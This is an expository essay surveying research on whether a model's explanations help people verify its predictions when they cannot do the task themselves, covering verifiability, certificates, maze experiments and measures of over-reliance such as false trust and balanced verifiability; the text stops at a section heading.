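# Using a model's explanations to check its predictions when a person cannot do the task

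## Checking an answer one could not have worked out

A machine-learning model can explain its answer, for example by marking the words that most influenced its prediction, writing out its reasoning, quoting a source or giving a proof. Engineers use explanations to find faults in a model. Explanations can also help with verification, which means finding out whether a particular answer is correct. This matters most when the checker, the person who must accept or reject the answer, could not have produced it alone. A checkable explanation lets the checker establish whether the answer is right with less effort or skill than doing the task would take.

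Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) created a small version of this situation in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Their judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words, and had 90 seconds to look at the story. That is enough time to read about 375 words at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute. One question asked what showed the humility of Si Pond, a space pilot. The two answers were that he had no idea he would count as a celebrity in a bar, the Kudos Room, and that he showed it through his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch.

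The judge saw a short argument beside each option, with quotations from the story. The argument for the Kudos Room was based on Si's pleasure at sitting in a place he had dreamed about in his spacecraft, and on his surprise when a woman recognised his space pin. The argument for the banquet was based on a line about how he would have liked something more tangible than a watch, which the writer took as a sign that he cared nothing for prestige. A judge could click on any quotation to see it in the story. Both sets of quotations are genuine, so confirming them does not show which scene answers the question. The correct answer is the Kudos Room. People wrote these arguments as a first step towards training models to write them. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate.

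### What earlier explanations were for

Models that explained their predictions already existed by 2022. Parrish and colleagues cited three projects that had produced them, but found "limited work on using those explanations to verify the model's prediction", particularly where a person could not do the task directly.

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They paid crowd workers to explain the labels in a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The workers saw the correct label before writing. Given "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", with the label "contradiction", a worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands. The researchers wanted to train models to write such explanations,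 and to see whether the explanations helped models learn better representations of sentences.

One of the researchers' models chose a label and then wrote an explanation for it. It labelled about 84% of the test pairs correctly. The researchers read its first 100 explanations but scored only the 80 that came with a correct label, and judged about 35% of those explanations correct. They left out the other 20 because they reasoned that an explanation for a wrong label could not be right. That was reasonable for their purpose, but those 20 cases matter most to a checker, who does not know which labels are wrong.

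In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on human explanations of commonsense questions, such as what people do in their time off work. They then gave its explanations to a second model, rather than a person, to pick the answer. The second model's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 72.6% on the development questions. On the test questions it reached 64.7%, compared with 95.3% for people, so people did not need help checking its answers.

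*From Recognition to Cognition* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) set out to test whether a model that answers correctly does so for the right reasons. Its data set has 290,000 questions about stills from films. For each question, the model picks one of four answers. It is then given the correct answer and picks one of four prewritten rationales for it. People scored 91% on the answers and 93% on the rationales, while the researchers' model scored about 65% and 67%.

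These projects were typical. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 data sets of human explanations and found three uses for them: as an extra training signal, as examples that teach models to explain their own predictions, and as a standard for grading models' explanations. Their list does not include helping a person decide whether to believe an answer.

Their review also names three forms an explanation can take. Highlights are parts of the input, such as words or sentences. Free-text explanations are in the writer's own words and can include facts missing from the input. Structured explanations follow a prescribed form, such as a chain of facts leading to the answer to a school science question. Take the claim that a race dog running on a track is running around its yard. The highlights would be "track" and "yard", while the free-text explanation in e-SNLI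 is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. When a program chooses the highlights by how much each word contributed to the model's prediction, they are called a feature-importance explanation. This looks the same as a person's highlights, but it describes how the model works rather than a person's reasons.

Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, objected to counting highlighted evidence as explanation because it leaves out how the evidence leads to the label. In one of Tan's examples, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* appeared in 1997, and the evidence is two sentences, one naming the album and the next giving 1 July 1997 as the release date of "it". Tan is right that the evidence does not spell out that "it" means the album, but any reader can work that out and see that the claim is true. Something that barely counts as an explanation can therefore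 be an excellent way to verify a claim, as long as the reader can supply the missing step.

### Why a person may be unable to do the task

Parrish and colleagues mentioned two sorts of obstacle. A long text may contain the answer in plain language but take more time to read than the checker has, and a dense technical text may require expert knowledge. A checker who lacks time, or access to all of the material, needs to be shown the right part of it. A checker who lacks expertise would not be helped by having the whole document and enough time to read it, so the explanation has to replace hard steps with easier ones.

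There are also tasks that nobody does well unaided. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, studied one of them, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People had done no better than chance on the same reviews in earlier work, but Lai and Tan's fairly simple classifier was right 87% of the time. For a task like this, there is no expert whose judgement an explanation could make available to a layperson.

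Parrish and colleagues named medical diagnosis, data annotation and deception detection as fields where explanations can help people. The list probably comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), whose introduction names the same fields in the same order. The studies behind the list only loosely support matching each field to one of the obstacles.

Patients lack the expertise to check a medical diagnosis, but the people in the cited studies were doctors. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists, who can diagnose prostate cancer themselves, before, during and after showing them a model's predictions about the disease. They asked what the pathologists wanted to know about the assistant, which was chiefly its general strengths and limitations, and did not test whether the pathologists could catch its errors. The other medical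 study on the list, by Lundberg and colleagues (2018), dealt with forecasting dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. Even specialists forecast this poorly, so the task is closer to spotting fake reviews than to pathology. Many more forecasting models of this kind have since been built. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, found that they consistently outperform conventional scoring tools but remain largely unadopted at the bedside.

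Data annotation fits this situation worst. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, had crowd workers sort books into nine categories and judge whether film reviews were favourable. Without help, the workers took about nine seconds an item and got 61.7% of the books and 78.0% of the reviews right. They could do the task, though imperfectly, but at that pace one person would need roughly 1,800 hours to label all 744,463 books in the collection. The workers also had no prediction to check, because the researchers showed them highlighted words but not the model's answer.

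Deception detection is the best match, but people may not see why the evidence a model highlights matters. Lai and Tan distinguished tasks in which a model imitates human judgement from tasks in which it can find patterns that are "unsalient, unknown, or counterintuitive" to people. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, called these modes emulating and discovering. In emulating tasks, such as identifying what a photograph shows, the correct labels come from human judgement. In discovering tasks, they come from a source independent of that judgement, such as records of whether a defendant committed a crime while on bail. In the hotel data, the word "Chicago" was a mark of fake reviews, apparently because people who imagine a stay name the city where a real guest would name particular places. A reader who sees only that "Chicago" is highlighted has little chance of guessing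 this.

The two modes are the ends of a continuum, as Lai and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, because a model that emulates experts is making discoveries from a novice's point of view. Medical diagnosis can therefore fall at either end, depending on who checks it. Tan added that most data sets of human explanations cover emulation tasks. This is unsurprising, because people can seldom explain a label they could not have assigned. They may not be able to explain even a label they can assign. Most drivers, for example, can predict that the car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain why.

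If the correct label records what competent people would judge, then a checker whom the explanation leads to the same judgement, for good reasons, has met the standard for correctness. But if the label records an event, the checker's sense that the answer has been well explained does not prove that the answer is correct. Lai and Tan point out that someone faking a review could copy a genuine one word for word. The two texts would then be identical but have opposite labels, so no explanation based on the wording could tell them apart.

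The story about Si Pond is at the emulation end. Anyone who spends twenty minutes on it can answer the question, so the experimenters know the right answer while the hurried judge does not. This makes the story a convenient stand-in for harder cases.

### What "checking" can mean

Suppose a model recommends a drug and shows the rules it used to choose it. A doctor could use the rules to predict what the model will recommend for the next patient. The doctor could also test whether the current recommendation follows from the rules, or try to find out whether the drug will work. People call all three "checking", but a doctor who succeeds at one may fail at another.

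Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested how well people could predict a recommendation and judge whether one was consistent with a set of rules. Participants read rules about the tastes or illnesses of imaginary aliens. One rule was to offer dairy or vegetables if the alien was calm, or if it was rainy and the alien was grumpy. In the simulation task, participants worked out a recommendation from the rules. In the verification task, they saw a recommendation and decided whether it agreed with the rules. In a counterfactual task, they decided whether that verdict would change if one of the facts changed.

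The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could bring outside knowledge to the task. This also meant that any answer consistent with the rules was true, because the rules are the only facts about the aliens. With a human patient, a choice of drug can follow correctly from the rules and still be wrong because the rules are mistaken. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defines verification as the process of determining whether an answer is correct, and the gap that Parrish and colleagues described is a gap in that kind of checking.

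Measures can also fail to distinguish agreeing with the model from being right. Schmidt and Biessmann scored explanations by how much information workers' labels carried per second about the model's predictions. An explanation that leads people to repeat the model's mistakes quickly scores well on this measure. They also computed the rate against the true labels, which is closer to what a checker cares about.

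An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model arrived at its answer. Wiegreffe and Marasović contrast this with plausibility, which is how well an explanation seems to people to support the answer. A checkable explanation does not have to be faithful or plausible. A sound proof shows that an answer is right even if the model reached it some other way. If the model made a lucky guess, a faithful explanation would reveal the guess but leave the answer as doubtful as before. Fok and Weld therefore call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to decisions about single answers. Plausibility can do harm, because a wrong answer may also come with a plausible explanation, and a checker who accepts that answer is over-relying on the model.

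A person and a model achieve complementary performance when together they do better than either does alone. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had appeared to help, and found that the pair had typically done better than the unaided person but worse than the unaided model. In the blood-oxygen study, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, doctors alone scored 0.66, the model alone 0.81, and doctors with the model and its explanations 0.78. The doctors would have scored higher by accepting every forecast without checking it. A gain over the unaided person is therefore not evidence that the person checked the model's predictions. To beat the model on a series of yes-or-no questions, the checker has to overturn more wrong answers than right ones.

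## When an explanation makes an answer checkable

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person do better than the model only to the extent that it lets the person verify the model's answer. They limit the claim to decisions about single cases, in which a model recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. It does not cover explanations that engineers use to debug a model or regulators use to audit one. They admit the theory may sound self-evident, but most research on explanations has had other goals.

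### Mazes and certificates

Their main example is a maze with one entrance and one exit, and the task is to decide whether any route connects them. A person working alone follows a corridor to a dead end, goes back to the last junction and tries another corridor, and may have to search the whole maze. If a model only answers "yes", the person can trust the answer, ignore it or solve the maze anyway.

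Now suppose the model also highlights a route. The person follows it square by square from the entrance, checking only whether it crosses a wall. If the route reaches the exit without crossing one, the answer is "yes", regardless of how the model found it or how often the model has been wrong before. A maze 50 squares wide and 50 high has 2,500 squares, but a route through 200 of them takes only 199 steps to check.

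Fok and Weld compare the highlighted route to a certificate, which in computer science is a piece of information that lets someone quickly confirm a "yes" answer. Their example is three-colouring, the problem of deciding whether one can colour a set of points red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Twenty points allow 3^20 colourings, or about 3.5 billion. A finished colouring is a certificate because anyone can check it by comparing the two ends of each line, and 20 points have at most 190 lines between them. A twenty-first point would triple the number of colourings but add at most 20 lines to check.

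Three-colouring is one of a large family of problems called NP-complete. Every "yes" answer to one of these problems has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, and a fast way to solve any one of them would give a fast way to solve them all. Nobody knows whether a fast way exists. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow called this the biggest open problem in mathematics and said he did not expect to live to see a proof. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe some problems are far harder to solve than to check.

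The comparison with mazes is loose. A computer can solve a maze quickly by spreading out from the entrance and marking each square it reaches, so it doesn't need a certificate to avoid an impossible search. The highlighted route saves human effort, but very little in a small maze, where a person can find the route about as fast as they could follow a highlighted one.

### Proving "yes" and proving "no"

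A route that runs through a wall does not prove the answer is "no", because the model may have missed another route. Likewise, a colouring with two red neighbours shows only that this colouring fails. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability. A checker who sees that the route crosses a wall knows the explanation has failed, but still has to solve the maze to learn whether the answer is wrong.

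A "no" answer needs a different kind of explanation. For a maze, the model could highlight a line of wall that separates the entrance from the exit. Anyone can trace that line, and if it has no gap, there is no route. Some sets of points have a short proof that three colours are too few, such as four points that are all joined to one another. But nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every set that needs more than three colours.

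Claims that one option is the best are also hard to check. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and ask which exit has the shortest route from the start. They expect that highlighting a route to the recommended exit would not help much, because the person would still have to find routes to the other two. They conjecture that showing the shortest route to each exit would help. This is true if the person can trust that each route is the shortest one to its exit. Otherwise, they would have to search the whole maze for shortcuts.

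### A worked example

In this invented example, a person has 100 mazes, each with several exits, only one of which can be reached from the entrance. Working alone, the person spends five minutes on each maze and gets 80 right. A model names the correct exit in 60 of the mazes and highlights a valid route to it each time. When the model names a wrong exit, its route must cross a wall, because no valid route to that exit exists. The person can check a route in 30 seconds and never misreads a wall.

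The person accepts the 60 valid routes, then tries to solve the other 40 mazes alone and gets 32 of them (80%) right, for a total of 92 correct answers. Checking takes 50 minutes and solving takes 200.

| What the person does | Correct answers out of 100 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer from the model | 60 | almost none |
| Solves every maze alone | 80 | 500 minutes |
| Checks every route and solves the maze if the route is broken | 92 | 250 minutes |

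In general, if the model is right in a share *a* of cases and the person in a share *h*, the pair is right in *a* + (1 − *a*)*h* of them. Checking saves time if it takes less than *a* times as long as solving, which here means less than three minutes. Fok and Weld make the same calculation for a model that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. Its help would raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%, or from 50% to 55%, but checking would save time only if it took less than a tenth as long as solving.

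The gain in accuracy depends on the person and the model failing on different mazes. Suppose instead that the person can solve all 60 mazes that the model gets right, but only 20 of the other 40. The person then gets 80 right with or without the model, and the highlighted routes only save time. The gain also depends on a reliable check. If the explanations persuade the person to accept half of the 40 wrong answers, the total in the original example falls from 92 to 76, which is worse than working alone.

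### Why feature importance usually fails

Fok and Weld contrast two examples in which a model highlights part of a text to explain its answer. In the first, the model is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a biography that gives Ulm as his birthplace. A reader who trusts the biography can verify the answer from that sentence alone. In the second, the model wrongly labels a film review positive and highlights its opening praise for the special effects, although the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader cannot tell from the highlighted praise whether something elsewhere in the review outweighs it. Verifying an overall verdict, like verifying that a route is the shortest, requires checking what the explanation leaves out.

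Feature importance can sometimes expose an obvious mistake. If a model diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor has reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think such checks seldom improve decisions. A model often makes a mistake for a believable reason, as with the film review. It can also be right for a bad reason, in which case the checker may reject a correct answer. And a checker who rightly rejects an answer still has to do the task from scratch.

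For some tasks, no explanation could make an answer checkable, because identical inputs can have different correct answers. A fake hotel review can be an exact copy of a genuine one, and two loan applicants may have identical records even though one repays and the other defaults.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) give a mathematical reason to think that explanations help by saving work. They define an explanation as something computed from the model's input and its prediction, and prove that it cannot raise the best score an ideal reasoner can expect from the input and prediction alone. A person looking at a maze already has all the information needed to solve it, so a highlighted route can help only by reducing the work. When the task is to judge a review, a list of influential words saves little work. The proof does not cover explanations that bring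 in new material, such as a passage from a document that the checker has never seen.

Even good passages can be insufficient for checking an answer that depends on the whole document. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people used a full PDF, a few retrieved passages or a language model's explanation to judge whether a model's answers were true. The passages and the explanations made checking more efficient without reducing accuracy overall. But when the answer was a list or a summary, accuracy was numerically lower with either of them than with the full PDF, and people who saw the model's explanation relied more on its answer.

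### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the idea with people in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They suspected that explanations had failed in earlier studies because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. In that case, a person has little reason to check and may just accept the answer.

The researchers ran five studies with a total of 731 crowd workers, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated model recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a route. The researchers generated the routes themselves, so that they were valid when the recommendation was right and went through a wall when it was wrong.

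Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no detectable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The researchers had predicted a reduction in the 25 by 25 mazes too. Other participants saw the same routes as written directions, such as "left, up, right", which did not reduce over-reliance at any size. Since the two formats carry the same information, the difference must come from how hard they are to use. This strongly supports the idea that the effort needed to check an answer matters.

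Turning the highlighting blue where the route crossed a wall made errors more obvious and reduced over-reliance further, to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. Participants also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, participants could give up some of their pay to see an explanation. On average, they gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for highlighted routes in medium-sized mazes than in easy ones.

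The design made checking easier than it would be with a real model. A broken route always meant a wrong answer, and participants had practised with feedback, so they could learn to treat any crossed wall as proof of an error. A real model might recommend the right exit but draw a broken route to it. The experiments therefore did not test what people do when the explanation is wrong but the answer might still be right.

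Vasconcelos and colleagues had previously tried the experiment twice with questions about Wikipedia articles, highlighting the answer in a text of one paragraph or five. They saw no large effect and stopped early. They suspect that even five paragraphs were easy to skim. Among participants given the five-paragraph text without highlights, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other mentioned skimming, scanning or searching. These samples are too small to show that the highlights were useless. But the highlights were much like the one Fok and Weld consider conclusive in the Einstein example. An explanation can be enough to verify an answer and still not help much if the person could have found the answer almost as easily without it.

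### The table of earlier studies

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 results from 25 papers. For each result, they marked whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the person and model achieved complementary performance, meaning that they did better together than either did alone. They judged that 24 of the explanations did not enable verification. In 21 of those cases, the person and model did not achieve complementary performance. In the other three they did, but so did people who saw only the model's answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

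Fok and Weld judged that the remaining five explanations enabled verification, and all five coincided with complementary performance. The tasks were a trivia game, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and multiple-choice questions about long texts.

If five "enables verification" labels had been assigned at random, the chance of their landing on exactly those five results would have been about 1 in 119,000, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the match. But Fok and Weld assigned the labels after the results were known. They do not say what criteria they used, and they mention no second rater who was unaware of the results.

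Two of the labels show why this matters. Parrish and colleagues' study, which used arguments about science-fiction stories, was labeled "no", even though judges could click on each quotation to see it in the story. A study by Bowman and colleagues, which also used questions about long texts but let people interact with the model, was labeled "yes". Follow-up questions may allow more thorough checking, so the difference is defensible. But if the results had been reversed, one could just as easily have argued that clickable quotations allow verification and a conversation does not.

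The table also cannot separate the effect of verification from the effect of explanation type. Feature importance accounts for 18 of the 24 results marked "no" and none of the five marked "yes". The same pattern would appear if feature importance were unhelpful for another reason, such as people finding it confusing.

Some of the five successes are less clear than they appear in the table. In the maze study, the gain in accuracy came from an exploratory analysis and was measured against people who saw the model's answer without a route. No group solved the test mazes alone, so the study lacks one of the comparisons needed to show complementary performance. In the Wikipedia study, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), more than 500 people received supporting passages, single sentences or human-written summaries of the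 evidence. The explanations helped, but they could also lead people to accept wrong answers.

A deeper problem is that the theory leaves unclear what counts as verification. Fok and Weld mention two studies in which explanations revealed serious model errors and so led to complementary performance. One is missing from the table, and the other is among the three doubtful cases, marked "no" for verification. Either exposing a serious error counts as verification and that label is wrong, or verification is not the only way an explanation can help. Fok and Weld also describe verification as a matter of degree. If any explanation that helped is then assumed to have enabled some verification, no experiment could contradict the theory. A proper test would have people rate how checkable each explanation is before anyone knew whether it improved decisions.

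### What the checker has to know

Fok and Weld accept that a checker needs to know enough about the task to recognise a solution. Someone checking a highlighted route through a maze has to know that walls block the way, which takes a moment to learn. Checking a highlighted region on a prostate scan requires knowing where the prostate is and that dark areas can indicate a tumour.

In 1980, the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who studied how groups solve problems, proposed that a solution is "demonstrable" only under certain conditions. The group must share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic, and have enough information. Members who cannot solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member who has solved it must have the ability, motivation and time to show the others. When a solution to a mathematical problem was demonstrable, a group needed only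 one member with the right answer. A model could take the place of that member, but only if the person using it knows enough to recognise a correct solution.

One of the five successes in the table shows how much this can vary. In *What can AI do for me* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018), trivia enthusiasts and crowd workers played a quiz game with a computer's help. The enthusiasts knew enough to overrule the computer when it was wrong. The crowd workers, who were novices and needed the help most, played more aggressively with it but were worse at telling useful help from misleading help. The table gives this study a single "yes", although the same explanations were easier for the enthusiasts to check.

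### Whether faithfulness matters

The researchers in the maze study chose the simulated model's answers and generated its routes, so the routes did not describe any reasoning by the model. The routes still helped people reject wrong answers. This supports Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation does not have to be faithful to be checkable. They point out that people also often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, which does no harm if others can check the justification. The numerical weights of a large linear model, by contrast, can show exactly how it combines its inputs, but nobody could use them to verify an answer.

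This argument works when the person can check the answer. A judge deciding on bail cannot check today whether a defendant will commit another crime. The judge can at most decide how far to trust the model in this case, and a faithful explanation can help with that. Similarly, the highlighted mark on the lung scan gives the doctor a reason to ask for a second reading, though it does not show that the patient is free of cancer. The doctor gets this warning only because the highlight is faithful. A method that highlighted whatever looked most convincing would have picked out lung tissue instead.

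Such a warning can improve decisions without verifying any of them. Suppose a model relies on marks outside the lung in 100 of 1,000 scans and gets 60 of those 100 right. Sending those scans to a second doctor who would get 80 right yields 20 more correct diagnoses, even if nobody knows which of the model's answers were wrong.

Fok and Weld would reply that explanations seldom reveal errors this clearly, though they grant that faithful explanations can teach people over time what a model is good at. The disagreement is partly about how often a faithful explanation exposes a bad process, which experiments on chains of thought have examined for language models. To catch an error this way, the checker must also be able to recognise a bad process. A doctor knows that a mark outside the lung should not decide the diagnosis. But a reader who sees "Chicago" highlighted in a hotel review cannot tell,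 even if the highlight is perfectly faithful, whether the model has made a mistake or found a real pattern.

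## Telling checking apart from trusting

In one study that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, people guessed which of two income categories a person belonged to. They were right 65% of the time alone and 73% of the time with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. They may have learned to tell the model's good guesses from its bad ones, or they may just have followed it more often. When a model is more accurate than a person, anything that makes the person follow it more raises accuracy, even an explanation that nobody reads. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance on AI, describes people who do well in this way as merely complying with the system.

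### What trust alone can achieve

Simple arithmetic gives the accuracy to expect from a person who never checks. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right in a share *a* of cases. The person follows it in a share *t* of cases and gives the opposite answer in the rest, without regard to whether the model is right. An answer taken from the model is right with probability *a*. An answer opposite to the model's is right only if the model was wrong, which has probability 1 − *a*. So

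accuracy = *a*·*t* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *t*)

In the income study, *a* is 0.75. Agreeing with the model in 80% of cases would give an accuracy of 65%, and agreeing in 96% would give 73%. A person who went from agreeing 80% of the time to 96% would show the whole gain without checking anything.

To rule this out, researchers need to know which answers people followed. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, divide decisions into four groups by whether the person followed or overrode the model and whether the model was right. Accuracy is the share of decisions in which the person followed a right answer or overrode a wrong one. People who follow the model equally often can therefore differ widely in accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the model is right two-thirds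 of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. They get everything right if they override only wrong answers, but 33.3% if they override only right ones. People who override at random would average 55.6% by this measure of accuracy.

The distance above the formula depends on how differently people treat right and wrong answers. If they accept a share *p* of the right answers and a share *q* of the wrong ones, then *t* equals *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*, and some algebra shows that their accuracy exceeds the formula by

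2*a*(1 − *a*)(*p* − *q*)

This difference is zero when people accept right and wrong answers at the same rate. Checking is hard to detect when a model is very accurate. A perfect checker, who accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, beats the formula by 50 percentage points if the model is right half the time, but by only 9.5 points if it is right 95% of the time.

Accuracy above the formula means that people distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not that an explanation helped them. Someone who can do the task will reject some wrong answers unaided, and can also use a confidence score beside each answer to decide which ones to doubt. The fair comparison is therefore with people who saw the same answers and confidence scores but no explanation.

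### An experiment with evenly matched partners

Bansal and colleagues made that comparison with a model about as accurate as its users. Crowd workers either judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were favourable, or answered 20 logical-reasoning questions of the kind used in the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). In pilot studies, people working alone got 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions right. The model got 84%, 84% and 65%. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and had about 100 in each condition after screening.

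Some participants worked alone. Others saw the model's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, one version of the explanation highlighted the words that weighed most towards the predicted label. A second version highlighted words for both labels, and a third did so only when the model's confidence was low. One of the researchers also highlighted phrases by hand, in case the automatic highlights were poor.

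No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so a researcher condensed explanations from a preparation book. The book explained only the correct options, so the researcher wrote a supporting argument for each incorrect option in the same tone, which made the arguments for wrong and right answers about equally polished. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%, so they could not earn it by copying the model, which was right 84% of the time.

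In all three tasks, every group with the model's help did better than people or the model alone. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% in the main study. Those who saw the model's answers and confidence scores scored 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words for the predicted label scored 88%. None of the explanations, including the handmade ones, significantly improved on the confidence score in any task.

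The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations therefore led them to accept more of the model's answers, whether right or wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could spot those mistakes themselves and, because they got feedback after every review, learned to rely on the model less.

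Participants' own descriptions of what they did are consistent with this. In 138 of the descriptions the researchers analysed, participants mentioned using the explanation, but in only 17 did they say they had used it to check the model's reasoning. In another 29, they said they had used it to read faster.

People could also have achieved the good results with confidence scores without checking any answers. In each set of 50 reviews, the model was right on 24 of the 25 about which it was more confident, and on 18 of the other 25. A person who accepted the model's answers on the first 25 and judged the rest alone, with the 82% accuracy that people had on beer reviews overall, would average 24 + 20.5 correct answers out of 50, or 89%. The group with confidence scores achieved the same accuracy. The lower-confidence reviews may have been harder than average, so the match could be partly luck.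 Still, a person and a model can evidently achieve complementary performance by dividing the work, without the person verifying any of the model's answers.

This strategy fails for a checker who cannot do the task. Someone who could only guess on the lower-confidence reviews would get 24 + 12.5 right, or 73%, and would do better to accept every prediction. Such a checker needs the explanation to judge what the participants in this experiment could judge by reading the reviews.

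### Measures that separate the two

In an invented example, a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A checker judges every answer twice, first without an explanation and then with one.

| Model's answer | Verdict without explanation | Number of answers | Correct verdicts with explanation | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |
| Right | Rejected | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |
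| Wrong | Rejected | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | Accepted | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |

With explanations, the checker accepts 57 + 15 = 72 of the 80 right answers and rejects 7 + 1 = 8 of the 20 wrong ones. The next table compares the resulting measures with those for a person who accepts every answer.

| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% | 80% |
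| Acceptance of right answers | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy expected from trust alone | 62% | 70.4% | 80% |
| False trust | 14.3% | 14.3% | 20% |
| Balanced verifiability | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

Accuracy rises by ten points, but 8.4 of those would come just from the checker following the model in 84 cases instead of 70. Only the other 1.6 come from telling right answers from wrong ones better. A report on the experiment could easily present the rise as a success if it left out the two acceptance rates. Both have gone up, which shows that the checker is following the model more often.

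False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) use this measure in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Here it is 10 out of 70 without explanations and 12 out of 84 with them, the same proportion. This may be the most important number for a patient or a customer who will act on the accepted answers.

False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, depends heavily on how often the model is right. If a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, false trust is 40% with a model that is right half the time, 14% with one that is right 80% of the time, and about 3% with one that is right 95% of the time, although the checker is equally gullible in each case. Palod and colleagues showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones, so that a model's high accuracy would not mask a participant's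 poor judgement.

Even with such a balanced set, false trust can fall while people accept more wrong answers. In that study, participants who saw only answers to difficult science and maths problems accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers and 60.4% of the right ones, which gave a false trust of 47.3%. Participants who also saw an argument for each answer accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers and 74.0% of the right ones. Their false trust was lower, at 43.9%, because the difference between the groups was larger for right answers than for wrong ones. False trust also does not count right answers that people reject, so a checker who accepts a single answer, and happens to be right about it, has no false trust.

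Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) designed balanced verifiability in *Justified or Just Convincing?* to avoid rewarding blind acceptance. They divide answers into the four groups in the first table, by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without the explanation. For each group, they compute the share of verdicts that are correct when the rater sees the explanation, and they average the four shares. In the example this gives (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.70 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.625. A rater who accepts everything scores 1 in both groups of right answers and 0 in both groups of wrong ones, so the average is 0.5 no matter how good the model is. Rejecting everything also gives 0.5, and so does an explanation that changes none of the rater's verdicts.

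The four shares are often more useful than their average. In the example, the explanation is good at reassuring people but nearly useless for catching mistakes. It leads the checker to accept 15 of the 20 right answers they had doubted, but helps them catch only one of the ten errors they had missed.

The score can mislead when a rater's verdicts are unstable. For example, a rater might judge every answer afresh each time, with an 80% chance of being correct with or without an explanation. Each group then has an expected share of 0.8 and the score is 0.8, although the explanation contributed nothing. A second round of verdicts without the explanation would show how much of a high score comes from this instability.

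Other researchers ask people for their own answer before showing the model's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this design to define over-reliance more narrowly, as abandoning a correct first answer for the model's wrong one. This isolates the influence of the advice, but only when the person and the model disagree at first. If they already agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model. The method is also less suited to people who cannot do the task, because their first answer is close to a guess, and on yes-or-no questions it will match the model's about half the time.

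### How much room there is for an explanation to help

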